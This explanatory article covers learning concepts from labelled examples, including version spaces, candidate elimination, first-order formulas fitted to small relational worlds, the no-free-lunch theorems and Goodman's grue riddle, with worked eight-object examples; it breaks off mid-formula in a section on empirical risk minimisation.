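# Learning a concept from positive and negative examples: why many rules fit a finite sample, and when the intended one can be recovered

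## What does it mean to learn a concept from labelled examples?

Concept learning is the task of finding a general rule from particular cases. A learner sees some objects, each labelled as inside or outside a category, and has to state the rule behind the labels or apply it to unlabelled objects. A child does this when working out which animals people call dogs, and a chemist does it when using a list of toxic and harmless compounds to find what the toxic ones have in common. Any finite set of labelled examples is consistent with many rules, so a learner can get every label right and still have the wrong rule.

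Several fields have worked on the problem, largely in separate vocabularies. In psychology, Bruner, Goodnow and Austin published experiments in 1956 in which people had to find a concept in an array of 81 instances, one for each combination of shape, colour, number of figures and number of borders (described in Wason, 1960, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*). The mathematical study of learning a language from examples goes back to a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold, who asked when a learner's guesses would eventually settle permanently on a correct answer (identification in the limit). According to Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, Gold was motivated partly by the question of how children learn to speak. In artificial intelligence, Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977) gave a method for finding every rule that agrees with a set of positive and negative examples, and discussed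 its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. Inductive logic programming, in which the learner's rules are small logic programs, dates as a field from a 1991 paper by Stephen Muggleton. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) traces the field's roots to Banerji's 1964 proposal to use predicate logic for learning and to later work by Michalski, Plotkin and Shapiro.

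### Eight objects and 256 concepts

A set of objects can differ in three yes/no attributes: red, large and round. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) gives "large and red and round" as typical of the concepts that early experimenters asked people to learn. Three attributes make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different objects. We can write each object as three digits, for red, large and round in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. So 101 is the small red round object, and 010 is large but neither red nor round. Each of the eight is an *instance*, meaning an object that can be labelled.

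A *concept* is a set of instances or, equivalently, a function that assigns yes or no to each instance. Each of the eight objects is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2⁸ = 256 concepts, including the empty set and the set of all eight objects. The *target* is the concept used to label the examples, which the learner is meant to find.

A *hypothesis*, or *rule*, is a description that the learner may propose, and the *hypothesis class* contains all the rules it is able to propose. One much-studied class consists of conjunctions, which join conditions on the attributes with "and". A conjunction can require a given attribute, forbid it or leave it open, which makes 3³ = 27 possibilities:

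- one conjunction with no conditions, which covers all eight objects;
- six with a single condition, such as "red", covering four objects each;
- twelve with two conditions, such as "red and round", covering two each;
- eight with three conditions, covering one each.

The empty concept, which "red and not red" describes, brings the total to 28. Mooney's lecture slides, *Inductive Classification*, reach the same total by counting the ways to write a conjunction. Mooney allows a fourth entry for each attribute, "no value is acceptable", which gives 4³ = 64 conjunctions. The 37 that contain this entry at least once all describe the empty concept, and the other 27 each describe a different concept.

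Conjunctions therefore express only 28 of the 256 concepts. "Red or round" is not one of them, because it covers six objects and no conjunction covers exactly six. A learner confined to conjunctions could never find that target, however many examples it received.

The learner's evidence is a *sample*, a finite set of labelled instances. In the sample used here, adapted from Mooney's slides, 111 and 101 are positive, and 100 and 011 are negative. The target, which the learner does not know, is "red and round". A rule is *consistent* with the sample when it gives every instance the right label. *Learning first-order definable concepts over structures of small degree* (Grohe and Ritzert, 2017) defines a hypothesis *H* as consistent with a sample *T* if *H*(*u*) = *c* for every pair (*u*, *c*) in *T*, where *u* is an instance and *c* its label, 0 or 1. Many writers use *fitting* the examples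 to mean the same thing.

### A rule and its extension

The set of instances that a rule covers is its *extension*. "Red and round" has the extension {111, 101}. "Small, red and round, or large, red and round" has the same extension, though it looks more like a list of the positive examples than a general rule. Rules with the same extension are *equivalent*, even if they are worded differently. Whether two rules are equivalent also depends on which instances are possible. In Mooney's version of the example, size has three values, and the longer rule misses the medium red circle, so it is no longer equivalent to the target, "red and round".

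Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, define a concept as a set, regardless of how it is written down. People sometimes mistake a new description of the same concept for a new concept. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing their own triples. He told them whether each triple conformed. One student announced that the middle number was the mean of the outer two. Told that this was wrong, the student tried three more triples, then announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. If the numbers are *a*, *b*, *c*, the two rules are *b* = (*a* + *c*)/2 and *c* = *b* + (*b* − *a*), which are equivalent. Wason found three students who restated a rule in new terms like this.

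How hard a concept is to learn depends a good deal on the form of its simplest available description, even though wording matters less than extension for deciding whether a rule is right. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, repeated a 1961 experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins that used the structure above: eight objects, three two-valued attributes, and concepts that cover four objects. Up to swapping attributes or their values, there are only six types of such concepts. The experimenters tested 120 students, 40 on each type. When one attribute determined membership, as in "red", students took 44 trials on average to reach an error-free run. For concepts such as "red exactly when round", they took 85. Three types that amount to a single attribute with exceptions took between 122 and 134. In the hardest type, all three attributes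 count equally, as in the set of objects with an odd number of the attributes red, large and round. Over the whole session, students erred on about 14% of trials with this type, against 1% with a single attribute. All six types cover the same number of objects, so the size of the extension cannot explain the difference. Nosofsky and colleagues remark that a logical rule for the hardest type, stated attribute by attribute, amounts to listing its members. English can express the same rule briefly with "an odd number of", which suggests that the length of a rule depends on the language available for stating it.

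### Objects in small worlds

Attributes describe an object on its own, but many concepts, such as "grandparent", depend on how an object relates to others. Examples of these concepts have to include relations. A *world* is a small finite structure made up of objects with their properties and relations, in which some objects are labelled positive. Here is one with three objects, one property and one relation.

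| Object | Red? | Points to | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | b | positive |
| b | yes | c | negative |
| c | no | a | positive |

The table follows a convention that Cropper and Dumančić describe as usual in inductive logic programming: any fact not listed is false. Objects a and b are both red and have opposite labels, so no rule about colour alone can fit. A rule about what each object points to can:

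∀y (Points(x, y) → Red(y))

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and the arrow inside the brackets means "if … then", so the formula means that for every object y, if x points to y, then y is red. In other words, everything x points to is red. The quantifier ∀ binds the variable y, but x is *free*, so the formula is true or false only once x is assigned an object. It is true of a, because a points only to b and b is red. It is false of b, which points to the non-red c, and true of c, which points to a. Its extension in this world is therefore {a, c}, which matches the labels.

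So is the extension of a different formula:

∃y (Points(x, y) ∧ Red(y))

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and", so the formula means that x points to at least one red object. The two formulas agree in this world only because each object points to exactly one thing. They differ in a world with objects d, e and f where only d is red, e points to d, f points to both d and e, and d points to nothing. There, "everything x points to is red" is true of d and e but false of f. It is true of d because a statement about every member of an empty collection counts as true in logic. "x points to a red object" is true of e and f but false of d. A label for either d or f would therefore rule out one of the formulas.

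A benchmark for language models by Batzoglou (2026), in *INDUCTION*, takes this form. Its worlds have two properties, P and Q, and two relations, R and S, and the model must produce one formula with x as its only free variable that works in several worlds at once. Some of the formulas nest one quantifier inside another, for instance

∀y (R(x, y) → ∃z S(y, z))

which is true of x when every object to which x bears the relation R itself bears S to something. Because each world is finite, a program can check any proposed formula exactly by running through the objects.

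Grohe and Ritzert allow a rule to refer to particular vertices. In their worked example, a single graph has some red vertices and four labelled ones, and the formula they fit refers to two specific vertices as well as to x. Such a rule is reasonable when the graph is fixed and only the remaining labels are in doubt, but it does not apply to a world that lacks those vertices.

### Fitting, predicting and recovering

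A learner can succeed by fitting the sample, by predicting the labels of new instances well, or by recovering the target. Fitting concerns only the instances already seen. The usual measure of prediction, which Grohe and Ritzert adopt, is the probability that the rule mislabels an instance drawn at random from the same source as the sample. *Recovery* means agreement with the target on every possible instance, including those that hardly ever turn up. The eight objects are enough to show how these three kinds of success differ. All four rules below fit the sample.

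| Instance | Label in sample | Red and round (target) | Round, and either red or small | Small and round, or large and red | Anything except 100 and 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | positive | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 101 | positive | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 100 | negative | no | no | no | no |
| 011 | negative | no | no | no | no |
| 110 | – | no | no | yes | yes |
| 010 | – | no | no | no | yes |
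| 001 | – | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 000 | – | no | no | no | yes |

The rule "anything except 100 and 011" excludes only the negative examples. It therefore classifies every example in the sample correctly, but it misclassifies every object outside the sample.

"Round, and either red or small" is wrong only about 001 (small, round and not red), so its error rate is the frequency of 001. If all eight objects are equally common, the rule errs one time in eight. If only one object in a thousand is 001, the rule is right 99.9% of the time, and a test on a hundred fresh objects has about a 90% chance of finding no error, even though the rule is not the target.

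A rule can predict well without fitting the sample perfectly. "Round" gives the wrong label to 011, which is in the sample. But where round objects are nearly always red, it predicts far better than "anything except 100 and 011", which fits. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* (Funk, Jung and Voellmer, 2026) proves a stronger result for a family of logical languages used to describe objects in databases, such as a male elephant that weighs at least three tons or has at least two daughters. Some fast algorithms always find a rule that agrees with as many of the examples as possible. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no such algorithm can also provide a general guarantee of good prediction from a reasonable number of examples.

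If the labels contain no mistakes, recovery implies the other two. Fit guarantees recovery when the sample includes every instance, which is practical with eight objects. With relational rules, an instance is an object together with its world, and there are infinitely many finite worlds, so no finite sample can include every instance. Batzoglou also distinguishes three notions of success, but uses compactness of the formula in place of recovery. Compactness has the practical advantage that one can measure it by counting symbols.

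Whether a learner must find the exact concept or only approximate it depends on the purpose. Jha and Seshia observe that researchers who synthesise programs from examples want the exact target, while some misclassification is acceptable in most of machine learning. Wason's students were told to discover the rule itself, which was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Six of the 29 got it at their first announcement and 22 announced something else, in nearly all cases a narrower rule such as "increasing intervals of two". Every triple that obeys the narrower rule also obeys the right one, so a student who kept proposing such triples would have heard "yes" each time.

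## How many rules fit a finite sample?

Suppose there are N possible instances, the sample correctly labels m different ones, and the learner may propose any concept at all. A consistent concept must agree with those m labels, but it can include or leave out each of the other N − m instances, so there are 2ᴺ⁻ᵐ consistent concepts. Each new label halves this number, and a single concept remains only when the sample contains all N instances. The number of rules is larger still, since many equivalent rules can describe the same concept.

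A new sample contains three of the same eight objects, written as digits for red, large and round. The red large round object (111) and the red large object that is not round (110) are positive, and the large round object that is not red (011) is negative. The other five objects have no label, so 2⁵ = 32 of the 256 concepts fit.

Far fewer conjunctions fit the sample. Only four of the 28 cover both 111 and 110: "red and large", "red", "large", and the conjunction with no conditions. The last two also cover the negative example 011, which leaves "red" and "red and large". These disagree about the small red objects, 101 and 100, so a label for either would decide between them. Both rules exclude 010, 001 and 000, so if the target is a conjunction, the learner already knows that these three are negative and gains nothing from their labels. If the learner instead allows all 256 concepts, a label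 for any unlabeled object leaves 16 of them.

Two textbook examples show the same gap on a larger scale. In *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a learner predicts which articles someone reads from four yes/no attributes, such as whether the article is about crime. In Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997), the target is the set of days on which Aldo enjoys his water sport, with each day described by six attributes such as sky and wind.

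| Task | Possible instances | Labelled | Concepts that fit | Conjunctions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, large, round | 8 | 3 | 32 of 256 | 2 of 28 |
| Articles | 16 | 5 | 2,048 of 65,536 | 2 of 82 |
| Days for water sport | 96 | 4 | about 5 × 10²⁷ of 8 × 10²⁸ | 6 of 973 |

### Version spaces and candidate elimination

The *version space* is the set of all rules in the hypothesis class that are consistent with the sample. The term comes from Mitchell's 1977 paper. If the learner is confined to conjunctions, the version space for the three labelled objects above contains "red" and "red and large".

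The obvious way to find the version space is to list every rule in the class and cross out each one that misclassifies an example. Mitchell (1997), in the lecture slides for his textbook, calls this list-then-eliminate. It works for a class of 28 conjunctions but not for an infinite class. Mitchell's *candidate elimination* algorithm avoids the list by storing only the most specific and most general rules in the version space.

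A set of rules has edges only if the rules have an order. One rule is *more general* than another if it covers everything the other covers and something else. "Red" is more general than "red and large", so "red and large" is more *specific*. Neither "red" nor "round" is more general than the other, because each covers objects that the other leaves out.

The specific boundary, S, contains the most specific consistent rules, meaning those with no consistent rule below them in this order. The general boundary, G, contains the most general ones. In the example, S is {red and large} and G is {red}. Any rule in the class that lies between a member of S and a member of G is consistent. It covers everything the S rule covers, which includes all the positive examples, and nothing that the G rule excludes, which includes all the negative ones. In a finite class, every consistent rule lies between the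 boundaries, so S and G determine the version space.

Before any examples arrive, S holds only the empty concept and G only "anything", the conjunction with no conditions. Each example then moves the boundaries:

- **Positive example.** The learner deletes from G every rule that fails to cover the example. It replaces each rule in S that fails to cover it with that rule's minimal generalisations, which stretch just far enough to take the example in. It discards any replacement that no longer lies below a member of G, or that is more general than another rule in S.
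- **Negative example.** The learner deletes from S every rule that covers the example. It replaces each rule in G that covers it with minimal specialisations, which shrink just enough to leave the example out. It discards any replacement that no longer lies above a member of S, or that is more specific than another rule in G.

Here is the algorithm at work on the three examples, followed by a fourth. The last two columns count what still fits.

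| Example | S | G | Conjunctions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | nothing | anything | 28 | 256 |
| 111 positive | red, large and round | anything | 8 | 128 |
| 110 positive | red and large | anything | 4 | 64 |
| 011 negative | red and large | red | 2 | 32 |
| 101 positive | red | red | 1 | 16 |

After the first positive example, S is a complete description of that object. The positive example 110 differs from it only in roundness, so the learner drops "round" from S, leaving "red and large". The negative example 011 already falls outside S, but G is still "anything", which covers it. The learner must add a condition to G that 011 fails, which could be "red", "small" or "not round". "Small" and "not round" would each also exclude a positive example, so G becomes "red". When 101 turns out to be positive, the learner drops "large" from S, and both boundaries are then "red".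 If 101 had been negative, the learner would have narrowed G to "red and large", and the boundaries would have met there.

The order of the examples changes the intermediate steps but not the result. If 011 had come first, G would have held all three conditions until 111 eliminated two of them.

Once the boundaries of the version space meet, it contains a single rule, but 16 concepts still fit all four labels. The version space excludes the other 15 only because they are not conjunctions.

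A learner that stores only one boundary cannot measure how much the examples leave undecided. Mitchell's chapter describes such a learner, Find-S, which updates S on positive examples and ignores negative ones. After the first three examples, Find-S outputs "red and large" but does not indicate that "red" also fits.

### When no rule is left

Candidate elimination permanently discards a rule at the first conflict, so a single wrong label can remove the target. Suppose the target is "red", and after the first three examples someone mislabels 101 as negative. The boundaries then meet at "red and large", so the learner seems to have finished. If the next example, 100, is correctly labeled positive, no conjunction fits all five labels and the version space is empty.

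Correct labels can have the same effect if the target lies outside the hypothesis class. For example, the target "red, or else small and round" covers five objects, so it is not a conjunction. It produces all four labels in the table, and the learner settles on "red". The error goes undetected until 001 appears with a positive label, which empties the version space. An empty version space therefore proves that something is wrong but doesn't identify the problem, and a single remaining rule may still be wrong.

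Mitchell acknowledges in his chapter that both algorithms are of limited practical use because they perform poorly on noisy data. *Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) relaxes the method by replacing elimination with intersection. The learner builds a version space for each piece of information and keeps the rules that belong to all of them. A version space need not be limited to rules that strictly agree with one label, so the learner can also use ambiguous or inconsistent data.

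### Version spaces for relational rules

With a fixed list of attributes, the version space is finite. Relations can make it infinite, even in a language as restricted as *conjunctive queries*, which are formulas that use only "there is" and "and", such as "x points to a red object". Ten Cate, Dalmau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Extremal Fitting Problems for Conjunctive Queries* that any query between two fitting queries also fits, as with conjunctions of attributes. But a boundary may not exist.

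This happens in a small example where the labels apply to whole worlds instead of single objects. The positive world has one object, which points to itself. The negative world has two objects, which point to each other. The query "you can follow three arrows and end where you began" is true in the positive world but false in the negative world, where a round trip always takes an even number of arrows. The same holds for five arrows, seven, or any other odd number. No two of these queries are equivalent, so infinitely many different queries fit the two examples.

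There is no most general fit either. Repeating a round trip of three arrows three times gives a round trip of nine. So the query for nine arrows is more general than the query for three, the query for 27 is more general still, and so on without end.

The specific boundary is simpler, because if any conjunctive query fits, there is a most specific one. Ten Cate and colleagues obtain it by taking the product of the positive examples. For two positive worlds, the objects of the product are pairs, with one member from each world. A relation holds between pairs only if it holds between their members in both worlds. The product keeps what the positive examples have in common, much as S dropped "round" after example 110.

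The product of the positive worlds can be very large. For ten worlds of ten objects each, it has 10¹⁰ objects. A query much shorter than the product often fits too, but for some samples even the shortest fitting query is exponentially longer than the sample.

### A formula that fits any set of worlds

Full first-order logic adds "or", "not" and "for every" to the language of conjunctive queries. With these additions, a formula can fit almost any labels on any finite set of worlds by describing the positive objects one at a time.

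The construction starts from a standard way to describe a world completely. The University of Washington's *Finite Model Theory Lecture 7* (2025) writes out this description for a three-element structure, and Dawar (2008) gives the general form. The description begins "there are n objects, all different, and no others", then lists every fact about them, including which relations do not hold. It is true only in that world and its exact copies.

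To describe one object instead of the whole world, we leave that object's variable free. Recall the earlier world in which a points to b, b to c and c to a. The objects a and b are red and c is not, and a and c are positive. A complete description of a is:

- there are objects y and z such that x, y and z are all different, and every object is one of these three;
- x and y are red, and z is not;
- x points to y, y to z and z to x, and there are no other arrows.

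Call this formula D_a(x), and write D_b(x) and D_c(x) for the corresponding descriptions of b and c. Then

D_a(x) ∨ D_c(x)

where ∨ means "or", is true of a and c and false of b, as the labels require. With more worlds, we write a description for every positive object in every world and join them all with "or".

The long formula covers all the positive objects, so it can fail only if a negative object also satisfies the description of a positive one. Two objects *look alike* if we can pair the objects of their worlds one to one, so that the two are paired with each other and corresponding objects have exactly the same properties and relations. An object satisfies the description of *a* if and only if it looks like *a*. So the long formula fits the sample whenever no positive object looks like a negative one.

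No first-order formula fits the examples when a symmetry of the world maps a positive example to a negative one. Suppose three objects each point to the next in a circle, and none is red. Moving each object one place round the circle leaves every fact unchanged, so any formula true of one object is true of all three. No formula can therefore fit one positive and two negative labels. Colouring one object red would break the symmetry, and every labelling would then have a formula that fits it.

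For a single world, this condition is a 1978 theorem of database theory. A first-order formula can define a relation exactly when every rearrangement that preserves the world also preserves the relation. Van Gucht, in *BP-Completeness*, credits the theorem to Bancilhon and Paredaens. Fletcher, Gyssens and colleagues (2009), in *On the Expressive Power of the Relational Algebra on Finite Sets*, proved a counterpart for several databases, where a single query must produce a given output from each one.

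Whether two objects look alike depends on the language. A formula without quantifiers can refer only to x's properties and to whether x bears a relation to itself. Both a and b are red and neither points to itself, so they look alike in this language, and no quantifier-free formula fits their opposite labels.

Restricting the language can also make it harder to find out whether any rule fits. In *The Complexity of Definability by Open First-Order Formulas*, Areces, Campercholi and colleagues (2019) compare how hard it is, in several languages, to decide whether a given set or relation in one finite structure can be defined. For full first-order logic, the problem is about as hard as deciding whether two graphs are copies of each other. It is harder for conjunctive queries, which cannot spell out each case separately as full first-order logic can. For them the problem is coNEXPTIME-complete,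 and so intractable in the worst case.

The case-by-case formula is long, but not astronomically so. *Logical complexity of graphs* (Pikhurko and Verbitsky, 2010) calls such a description exhaustive and "rather wasteful", and notes that its length grows with the square of the number of objects. With the two properties and two relations of Batzoglou's benchmark, a complete description of an object in a ten-object world lists 2 × 10 + 2 × 10² = 220 facts, besides the clauses that fix the number of objects. Ten such worlds with half their objects positive would need 50 descriptions and 11,000 facts. By comparison, the rule "everything x bears R to itself bears S to something" mentions two relations, once each.

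A learner with this much freedom cannot tell from a finite sample that the target is outside its class. Suppose an object is positive whenever its world contains an even number of objects. No first-order formula expresses this for worlds of every size, as the University of Washington lecture explains. Yet the labels never conflict, because objects that look alike are in worlds of the same size. Every finite sample from this target therefore has a case-by-case formula that fits it, so the version space never becomes empty.

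### Describing the negatives instead

We could equally well describe the negative objects and exclude them. In the three-object world, this gives

¬D_b(x)

where ¬ means "not". The formula is true of everything except objects that look like b, and it too fits all three labels.

The two long formulas are the narrowest and broadest that fit the sample. Any first-order formula that fits must cover the positive objects and their look-alikes, and exclude the negative objects and their look-alikes, so it lies between D_a ∨ D_c and ¬D_b. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes the same situation for attributes. If the hypothesis class contains every concept, S contains the concept that treats all unseen examples as negative, and G contains the one that treats them all as positive.

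We can compare the long formulas with the two short ones from the previous section, "everything x points to is red" and "x points to a red object". The second world also comes from that section. In it, only d is red, d points to nothing, e points to d, and f points to d and e.

| Formula | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in sample | positive | negative | positive | – | – | – |
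| Everything x points to is red | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| x points to a red object | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| x looks like a or c | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| x does not look like b | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The long formulas agree on a, b and c and on exact copies of them, but they disagree about every other object in every other finite world. Even a trivial change to a world makes them disagree. If we add a fourth object to the first world, with no arrows to or from it, D_a becomes false of a, because a's world now has four objects. "Looks like a or c" becomes false of all four objects, and "does not look like b" becomes true of all four, including b. The short formulas still have the same truth values for a, b and c as before.

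There are more options than the long formulas. No two of d, e and f look alike, so we can add the description of any of them to D_a ∨ D_c and the formula will still fit the sample. Adding any combination of the three, including none, gives 2³ = 8 formulas that fit, each with different predictions for the second world. We can do the same with a third world, and with as many more as we like. This is the count from the start of the section with no upper limit on N, so infinitely many non-equivalent formulas still fit however many worlds the learner has seen.

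Choosing the worlds carefully helps only against alternative formulas the designer has thought of. Batzoglou's generator keeps a fixed pool of about 1,500 alternatives, made up of simple shortcuts, slightly altered versions of the reference formulas, and more complex distractors. When it builds a standard problem, it accepts a new world only if that world refutes at least one surviving alternative. This form of list-then-eliminate can remove many plausible wrong answers. It cannot remove the case-by-case formulas, because a solver can write one after seeing the worlds, and language models do sometimes answer with long formulas that split into cases. Batzoglou therefore does not claim that the worlds single out the reference formula.

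## Why can the examples alone not choose among the rules that fit?

If a learner allows every concept, a majority vote among the concepts that fit the sample is tied on each new object. Mitchell uses this argument in his textbook chapter to show that a learner without any bias cannot generalise.

The proof sorts the concepts that fit the sample into pairs. Let x be an object outside the sample and C a concept that fits. Let C′ be the concept that differs from C only on x. Because x has no label in the sample, C′ fits too. Making the same change to C′ gives back C, so each concept that fits belongs to exactly one pair, and exactly one concept in each pair includes x. Therefore, exactly half of the concepts that fit include x.

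In the sample where 111 and 110 are positive and 011 is negative, the digits again stand for red, large and round. Of the 32 concepts that fit this sample, 16 include the small red round object, 101, and 16 exclude it. For example, "red" includes 101, while "red, but not both small and round" excludes it, and the two concepts agree on every other object. A label for 101 leaves 16 concepts, of which eight include 100 and eight exclude it. Even when seven of the eight objects have labels, two concepts remain, and they disagree about the last object.

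The same pairing works for first-order formulas. With D_d, the previous section's complete description of an object d, we can reverse the label that a formula φ gives to d and its look-alikes and to nothing else:

(φ(x) ∧ ¬D_d(x)) ∨ (¬φ(x) ∧ D_d(x))

If no labelled object looks like d, this formula fits the sample whenever φ does.

To choose among the rules that fit, a learner needs a bias, which Mitchell (1980), quoted by Gordon and desJardins, defines as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Lecture notes by Riddle (1999) define a learner's inductive bias as a minimal set of assumptions that, together with the examples, entail its classifications. For candidate elimination, the assumption is that the hypothesis class contains the target. Both remaining conjunctions exclude 000, but without that assumption the three labels above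 don't determine how to classify it.

### Restricting the rules or ranking them

A learner that can express only conjunctions has a *restriction bias*, because it cannot express any other kind of rule. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* contrasts this with a *preference bias*, where the learner can express every concept but favours some over others. The textbook's example is a learner that uses decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about an object's attributes. Decision trees can represent every concept, but the learner favours small ones. A program that builds a single tree from the top down also has a *search bias*, because the tree it reaches depends on how it searches.

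The difference matters when the target is not among the favoured rules. When the target was "red, or else small and round", the conjunction learner of the previous section settled on "red" and had no rule left once 001 was labelled positive. Given the same labels, a learner that allows all 256 concepts and picks the rule with the fewest conditions, joined by "and" or "or", also settles on "red" at first. The positive label for 001 then moves it to "red or small". That rule wrongly includes 000, and the negative label for 000 moves the learner to the target.

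Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) saw the restricted language as a fundamental difficulty for the methods of their time, because a program cannot learn a concept that its language cannot describe. They proposed that programs extend their own language when necessary. A preference bias excludes no rules in advance, but if it suits the target concept badly, the learner may need labels for nearly every object.

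### Averaging over every target

We can know that a learner needs a bias without knowing which one to give it. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed that every learner does equally well on average over all possible targets. This is one of the "no-free-lunch" theorems.

Here, a learner is any function that takes a sample and returns a concept. We count only its mistakes on objects outside the sample. Suppose a learner returns "red" after the first three labels. The target could still be any of 32 concepts, one for each way to label the five unlabelled objects.

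| Mistakes on the five unlabelled objects | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible targets | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The average is 2.5 mistakes out of five. The numbers would be the same if the learner had returned "red and large" or any other concept.

To state the theorem in general, fix which instances are in the sample, leaving at least one out. Draw the target f from the uniform distribution U, which gives every concept the same probability. Then for every learner A,

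E_{f∼U}[error rate of A outside the sample] = 1/2

where E stands for the expected value, here the average over all targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which again makes eight instances and 256 concepts. Wolpert's original setting also allows noisy labels, so that each instance has some probability of being positive. The average then runs uniformly over those probabilities. The result need not hold for other ways of measuring error.

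*Cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning methods, trains each method on part of the sample, tests it on the rest and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. *Anti-cross-validation* keeps the one with the most. Under Wolpert's averaging, the two do equally well on new instances.

The theorem does not imply that learners do equally well in practice, because how well each one generalises depends on how closely it is aligned with the targets it meets. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform distribution over targets as a mathematical tool and denies that the theorems are a reason to assume it. He concludes that a user needs an assumption about the targets to justify preferring one method. He also points out that when two methods have equal averages, one may still beat the other by a certain margin on some targets and never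 lose by that margin on any. He speculates that this could eventually provide a reason to prefer cross-validation.

Critics usually object that uniform averaging assumes the worst case for learning. If all concepts are equally likely, the pairing argument shows that an unlabelled object has a 50% chance of being positive, however many labels the learner has seen. Rao and colleagues argued in 1995 that this assumption describes a random universe in which nobody can learn anything, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning can succeed only if we exclude such artificial cases.

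Wolpert has answered that other distributions over targets could favour either method, and that the methods perform equally well again if we average over all distributions. This second average also uses equal weights, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that it needs the same defence as the first. They also question whether it makes sense to suppose that an objective distribution generates learning problems.

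They defend a weaker claim that involves no averaging: for every learner that uses only data, there is a target on which it does badly and another learner does well. Suppose a learner returns "red" after seeing the three labels in the eight-object example. Let the target agree with those labels and differ from "red" on the other five objects. The target is then {111, 110, 010, 001, 000}, and the learner is wrong about every unlabelled object. A learner that always returns this set, whatever the sample, makes no mistakes on this target. We can construct such a target against any learner, so no method recovers every target from an incomplete sample. This holds whether or not one accepts the uniform distribution, and it is the part of the no-free-lunch results that matters most for recovery.

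### Green and grue

Both restrictions and preferences usually presuppose a list of basic attributes, such as red, large and round. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed, in an argument known as the new riddle of induction, that the choice of list can determine what a learner predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* (2014) sets out the argument.

An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first rule predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

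We can define a similar attribute for the eight objects by calling an object *matched* if it is both red and large, or neither red nor large. A red object is then matched exactly when it is large. Suppose the sample consists of the four red objects.

| Object | Red? | Large? | Matched? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | positive |
| 110 | yes | yes | yes | positive |
| 101 | yes | no | no | negative |
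| 100 | yes | no | no | negative |
| 011 | no | yes | no | – |
| 010 | no | yes | no | – |
| 001 | no | no | yes | – |
| 000 | no | no | yes | – |

A learner that always returns the most general conjunction that fits the examples will return "large" if its attributes are red, large and round, but "matched" if they are red, matched and round. The evidence and the procedure are the same in both cases, but the predictions differ for every unlabeled object.

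"Matched" is a compound of red and large, and "grue" is a compound of two colours and a date, but this does not show that they are more artificial than "large" and "green", which can be defined as compounds too. An object is large if it is both red and matched, or neither red nor matched. For the colours, Goodman defined *bleen* by swapping green and blue in the definition of grue. If we start with grue and bleen, "green" means grue if someone examines the object before t, and bleen otherwise. Because the two languages mirror each other exactly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no criterion of grammar or meaning can separate the predicates we may use for induction from the rest.

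When two rules have the same record of success, Goodman's own solution favors the one whose predicates are better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used them in more past predictions. "Green" is far better entrenched than "grue", so the rule that uses "green" is preferred. This describes how people choose predicates but doesn't show that their choices lead to true predictions. The students in the experiment by Nosofsky and colleagues apparently had a similar preference, since they learned single attributes in about half as many trials as "exactly when" concepts, which have the same form as "matched".

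Giving a new object the label of the examples it most resembles runs into the same difficulty. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* discusses Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling" theorem, according to which any two different things have the same number of predicates in common. If each of the 256 concepts on the eight objects counts as a predicate, any two objects share 2⁶ = 64 of them, because a concept that contains both can include or leave out each of the other six. By this count, 111 is as similar to 000 as it is to 110.

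Blumson calls it absurd that everything should resemble everything else equally, and mentions ways to avoid this conclusion, such as a "sparse" conception on which not every predicate stands for a genuine property. If only red, large and round count, 111 and 110 agree on two attributes, and 111 and 000 agree on none. But similarity then depends on which attributes are listed. 111 is closer to 011 than to 001 when "large" is on the list, but closer to 001 when "matched" replaces "large". In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem.

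### Guarantees relative to a class of rules

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any learner working from data alone has a bias, but they deny that standard methods therefore lack justification. They argue that many methods take two inputs, a sample and a hypothesis class, which they call a *model*. The user supplies the bias by choosing the model, and we can then ask whether the method makes good use of it.

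*Empirical risk minimisation*, for example, picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. Suppose the class F is finite and the sample consists of n independent draws from a fixed source. On average, the error rate of the chosen rule on new draws exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most

√(ln |F| / 2n)

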